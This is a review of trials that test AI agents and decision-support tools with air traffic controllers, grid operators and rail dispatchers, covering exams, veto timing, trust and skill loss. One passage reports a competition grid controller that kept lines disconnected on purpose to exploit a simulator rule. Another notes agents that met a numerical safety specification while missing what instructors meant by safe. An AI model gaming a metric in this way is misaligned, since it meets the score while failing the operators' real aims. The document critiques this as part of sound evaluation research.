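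Adjustable settings carry over to teams more easily than imitation does. A joint policy could take the preferred separation distance as an input, much as a preference-conditioned policy takes objective weights. But with more than two aircraft, leaving ten miles between A and B may leave only six between B and C. The policy would then also need an input for which distance the controller would rather reduce, and controllers were not asked to make that choice in either experiment.

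## Testing systems with qualified operators and in control rooms

To judge a whole system instead of a single advisory, professionals have to watch it handle a full traffic situation or use it in their own work. Few AI systems have been tested in either way, and the main examples use rules or optimisation rather than learned multi-agent policies.

### AI agents in an exam for trainee controllers

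*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which AI agents took simulator exercises normally used to test trainee controllers. The trial was part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic control company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute.

New NATS trainees start with a five-month course called Basic, which follows UK regulations. They practise on about 30 exercises in a fictional sector and then take test exercises they have not seen before. Carvell and colleagues rebuilt these exercises in their own simulator and held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide what to mark. They kept four of the course's six competencies:

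- Safety: keeping aircraft at least the required distance apart, without relying on later instructions to do so.
- Controlling: guiding aircraft with accurate turns and timely climbs and descents.
- Planning: foreseeing conflicts and preparing for them.
- Coordination: handing aircraft over to the next sector at the agreed level.

They left out communication, since the agents send instructions through software instead of by radio, and human factors, such as resilience after a mistake.

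Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute test exercises. An instructor watched each run, graded every competency on a four-level scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and gave reasons in a written report. A certified assessor then considered the reports together and decided whether each competency was satisfactory. Candidates must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and a small isolated error rarely fails a candidate, but a pattern of errors can.

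The trial tested two prototypes, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows a decision tree based on interviews with experts, training materials and instructors' comments. Falcon plans a series of waypoints and altitudes for each aircraft and improves the plans with an evolutionary algorithm. Neither is a learned multi-agent policy, but the same exam could test one that can send instructions to the simulator.

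The table shows which competencies the assessor found satisfactory.

| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither agent passed, but the written reports helped Hawk's developers improve it. In the first round, three aircraft missed their exit levels, and the assessor noted that Hawk had not tried making one of them circle to lose height. Hawk's plans also seemed to overlook the overall traffic situation. The developers changed its rules to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and in August every aircraft left at its agreed level. Some of this improvement may be specific to the test exercises, because the developers worked from reports on the first round.

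Falcon got a perfect score for coordination because its developers had made the exit conditions a constraint. It scored lower than Hawk on controlling because, according to Carvell and colleagues, it searches for highly optimised paths, whereas instructors expect the orderly, repeatable techniques they teach.

#### Separation kept but not ensured

The assessor's main objection was about safety, although both agents always kept aircraft far enough apart, according to the summary comments. Trainees learn to give instructions that remain safe even if no further instruction follows. Suppose aircraft A has to climb through the altitude of aircraft B, which is crossing at 25,000 feet. A careful controller first clears A to 24,000 feet. If the radio then fails, A levels off safely below B. An agent might instead clear A to 30,000 feet immediately and turn it later, before the two paths cross. The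 aircraft may never come close, but their safety depends on the second instruction arriving in time. The comments on Hawk listed six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance.

A reward that penalised only actual losses of separation would therefore have missed the fault for which both agents failed. The agents met the numerical specification, but it did not fully express what instructors meant by safe. Carvell and colleagues plan to turn the instructors' feedback into reward functions and then have experts assess the resulting behaviour.

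To check whether instructors agree with one another, at least seven of them independently graded each of 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, far above chance, and they were as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees. Two instructors can still disagree about a run at this level of correlation, so it helps that an assessor reviews several reports.

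A later Bluebird agent, Mallard, checks for this kind of safety directly. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, designed it to simulate each plan before issuing any instruction. The simulations include different winds, slow pilots and 15 minutes without radio contact. Mallard chooses from a library of strategies that controllers would recognise, because optimised routes can look erratic to them. It is meant for future airspace with fixed parallel lanes. Controllers have given it only preliminary reviews, and it has been tested only in simplified scenarios.

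### What controllers would delegate

The Bluebird exam tests whether an agent can control traffic by itself, not whether a controller could work alongside it. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, studied how the two might share the work. They designed CODA, an assistant that takes on more or fewer routine tasks depending on traffic, workload and signs of the controller's mental state. It has three modes:

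- Manual: CODA monitors the traffic and provides information.
- Proactive-Light: CODA recommends an action and waits for the controller to confirm it.
- Proactive-Strong: CODA announces an action and carries it out unless the controller vetoes it.

The researchers discussed successive versions of the design in three workshops between November 2023 and October 2024. Eight expert controllers took part, four in the first workshop and two in each of the others. All were instructors with more than 15 years of experience. Three student controllers joined the first workshop.

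The controllers saw the most value in delegating routine work, such as simple procedural changes and normal coordination with other sectors. Controllers were to keep responsibility for resolving conflicts, a limit that was also part of CODA's design. However, they could not classify every task as critical or non-critical by its name alone. Managing a holding pattern, for instance, may be routine with a few aircraft and critical with many. A controller may also delay a simple instruction on purpose to keep options open, and an assistant that issued it would disrupt that plan.

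The prototype gave controllers five seconds to veto, which they called much too short. They said 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still, and they wanted to be able to take a task back at any point before CODA started on it. They also wanted five or six minutes' notice of mode changes, because a change affects how they plan their work, and they found three minutes uncomfortably short. These figures all come from the last workshop, which had only two controllers, so they are a starting point for experiments rather than established limits.

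A long veto period suits occasional routine tasks better than a stream of commands. The action-stacking policy described earlier issued 81 instructions per half hour to keep two aircraft apart. If each instruction waited 15 seconds for a possible veto, and the waits did not overlap, the controller would have an instruction pending two-thirds of the time. A busy team of agents would need a different arrangement, such as having the controller approve a whole plan.

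The controllers wanted to know what CODA was doing and what its task labels meant, but they did not want constant explanations. For example, a warning about their own tiredness should just read "fatigue", with details available on request. Having to check the assistant constantly would defeat its purpose. The controllers asked for information to appear on the radar screen itself, with a symbol beside anything CODA had changed.

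These preferences come from discussions of prototypes in workshops that did not measure whether CODA improved anyone's work. What people ask for in a discussion may differ from what helps them in heavy traffic, so the controllers' suggestion to demonstrate the assistant during five to ten minutes of significant traffic is sensible.

### Several options for grid operators

The planning tool GridOptions has gone further than CODA because operators use it in a control room. TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, developed it with partners to prevent overloaded power lines. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as the first decision-support tool used in real control rooms to relieve the grid by changing its layout.

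Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, explain how it works. The first version covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch grid where new solar parks have strained the lines. Operators assess the next day's grid in the evening, so the calculation can take about an hour. It has five steps:

1. The program calculates the load on every line for each permitted grid layout at each time of the next day, both normally and with one component out of service.
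2. It keeps layouts that remain safe for long periods, so that operators would not have to switch often.
3. It draws many random sets of weights on goals such as low line loads and few switching actions. For each set, it finds several of the best plans for the day.
4. It groups the plans by which substations they change, and selects the best plans in each group for different goals. This leaves about 20 to 30 plans.
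5. It checks these plans with the more exact simulator that TenneT uses in its normal operations.

Keeping several plans for each set of weights can preserve options that a weighted sum would never rank first. In the earlier example with three drone policies, the middle policy never ranks first but ranks second at coverage weights of 0.4 and 0.8.

Grouping plans by substation gives the operator options that differ in practice as well as in score. Suppose the two highest-scoring plans both depend on a substation where a repair is running late. An operator who knows about the repair can choose a plan from another group, even if the program had no information about it. The operator compares the plans in a table that shows line loads and switching actions for each hour, with overloads in yellow or red.

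The tool uses optimisation rather than a learned policy. According to Viebahn and colleagues, relatively simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%. However, generating new plans every day took too long and gave operators too many unfamiliar plans to understand. In its first deployment, the tool therefore offered a fixed shortlist and calculated only how each plan would perform the next day. The developers intended to revise the shortlist perhaps once a month, after going through new plans with the operators.

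#### How the operators found it

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, who were senior operators. Each worked through 11 small tasks in a separate session in the control room. Three later used the tool more freely and filled in questionnaires on workload and usability.

| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Average score | Operators |
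|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI decision support | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |

No operator failed a task. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The operators had little experience with AI tools, and their trust was moderate.

The workload and usability scores are weaker evidence. The researchers had chosen two of the three operators for their especially good performance on the tasks. A workload score of zero also suggests that the session was much easier than a difficult shift. The test included no stressful situations or poor plans, so it could not show whether operators would notice bad advice. Neither paper on GridOptions reports how often operators adopt one of its plans, which is the most direct measure of acceptability.

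### Advice that arrives in the wrong place

Experience on German railways shows why use under pressure should be tested separately. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a tool that recommends changes to the order, track or route of trains. Dispatchers read each recommendation in a separate window, find the trains on their main display, and then telephone the signaller who carries it out. Zieger and Richta report that dispatchers therefore leave recommendations unused, especially when there are many conflicts at once, which is when they most need help.

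To fix this, they propose showing the advice on the main display and letting the dispatcher send it to the signaller with a click. Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* reported in November 2025 that the tool was active in four regions and that DB InfraGO planned to integrate it into dispatchers' screens by December 2026. A low acceptance rate may thus be due more to telephone calls than to the quality of the advice.

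DB InfraGO chose mathematical optimisation over machine learning to make the decisions. The company must treat all train operators equally, and Zieger and Richta argue that equal treatment is hard to prove with a learned policy whose choices nobody can easily explain. The tool uses machine learning only to help the optimiser find a solution faster.

Some grid operators already let AI act without approval in a narrow task. Swissgrid uses an AI tool that selects the cheapest offers of control energy, the reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance, and activates them automatically. Operators regularly check the results (Swissgrid, 2026). The tool is closer to CODA's strongest mode than to GridOptions, which leaves every decision and action to a person.

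### AI4REALNET in simulation and with operators

AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, due to run until March 2027. Its clearest result with working operators is the GridOptions evaluation, which it helped fund.

Most of its other results come from simulation. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the official summary of the project's work up to September 2025, lists reinforcement learning agents for power grids and railways that divide a large network into smaller problems. It also describes teams of agents that negotiate with one another under a human "director", and a method for designing airspace sectors interactively. One agent that learned by imitation outperformed agents trained with deep reinforcement learning. The project defined 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios, and procedures for measuring operators' trust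 and workload, but the summary includes no results from using them with operators.

In *AINETUS*, Bessa announced plans to combine the project's software in April 2026 on a computer system at RTE, the French grid operator. This would make tests with operators easier, but it would not mean the software was being used to run the grid.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), also from the project, recommends limiting GridOptions to advice until it has proved reliable, robust and easy to explain. It also suggests letting operators enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's. This would let operators test their ideas and could show developers which preferences the tool doesn't account for.

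A recent grid competition named after the project shows how far a simulated score can be from a result in a control room. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that kept a simulated grid running to the end in 189 of 208 test scenarios. The controller generates possible actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead, and compares their effects on overloads and costs, without a learned decision rule.

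The controller also exploited a competition rule. The simulator attacks power lines at random times, but cancels an attack if any line on the target list for that region is already out of service, so the controller deliberately kept selected lines disconnected. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that this tactic depends on the competition's rules. Disconnecting one line would not protect the rest of a region from a storm, and an operator would probably object to giving up a working line for that purpose.

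### When the score and the teammate's appeal differ

Cooperative games offer a cheaper way to study how people respond to an AI partner over a whole task. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) was an early and influential study of this kind. In Hanabi, players cannot see their own cards and rely on limited hints from their teammates. People played with a rule-based agent and with a learned agent trained to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, but did not know which was which.

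The two kinds of team achieved similar scores, with no statistically significant difference. But people clearly preferred the rule-based agent and rated it better on nearly every question about things like trust and teamwork.

In *Human-AI Collaboration: Trade-offs Between Performance and Preferences* (2025), Mayer, Karny and colleagues looked for the reasons behind such preferences. They compared five agents that adapted to their human partner in different ways and to different degrees. People preferred agents that took their actions into account over agents that only maximised performance, and taking people's actions into account did not have to lower the team's score. People also seemed to dislike very unequal contributions, which suggests that they wanted a meaningful part in the work.

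Operators are in a different position from game players. Someone supervising three drones may be happy to let them do all the flying, and a grid operator cannot choose a pleasant assistant over a safe one. The games are still useful for testing because they show that developers should record the team's result and people's ratings separately.

### What short trials miss

Trust changes with experience, but most of these trials lasted minutes or hours. Suppose an adviser makes one serious mistake in every 200 proposals. A session with 20 proposals has a 90% chance of containing no serious mistakes. Such a session can show how operators respond to good advice, but not whether they will still check it carefully after several months without a problem.

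In the GridOptions test, operators sometimes skipped the last step, which was to view the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. This is reasonable with a fixed shortlist, but if a later version proposed new plans every day, the same habit could lead an operator to approve switching actions without looking at them.

Operators may also lose skills they no longer practise. The controllers in the CODA workshops recommended moderate use of the assistant for this reason, and Mussi and colleagues include preserving human skills among the requirements for AI in these control rooms. To measure any loss of skill, researchers would have to test how well operators work without the system, both before it is introduced and after months of use, and compare them with colleagues who never had it.

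Rare emergencies are the hardest to test. If a type of failure happens once in 500 shifts, a trial of 20 shifts has only a 4% chance of including one. Researchers can stage the failure in a simulator, but participants often expect something to go wrong and may watch more closely than they would on an ordinary night shift. A better test would insert the failure without warning into operators' regular simulator training, after they have used the system long enough to rely on it.

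Results from one group of operators may not apply to another. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, found that watches, the groups of staff who work the same shifts, have distinct cultures that affect how they control traffic and use their tools. Researchers who run a trial with a single watch could therefore mistake its habits for the preferences of controllers in general.
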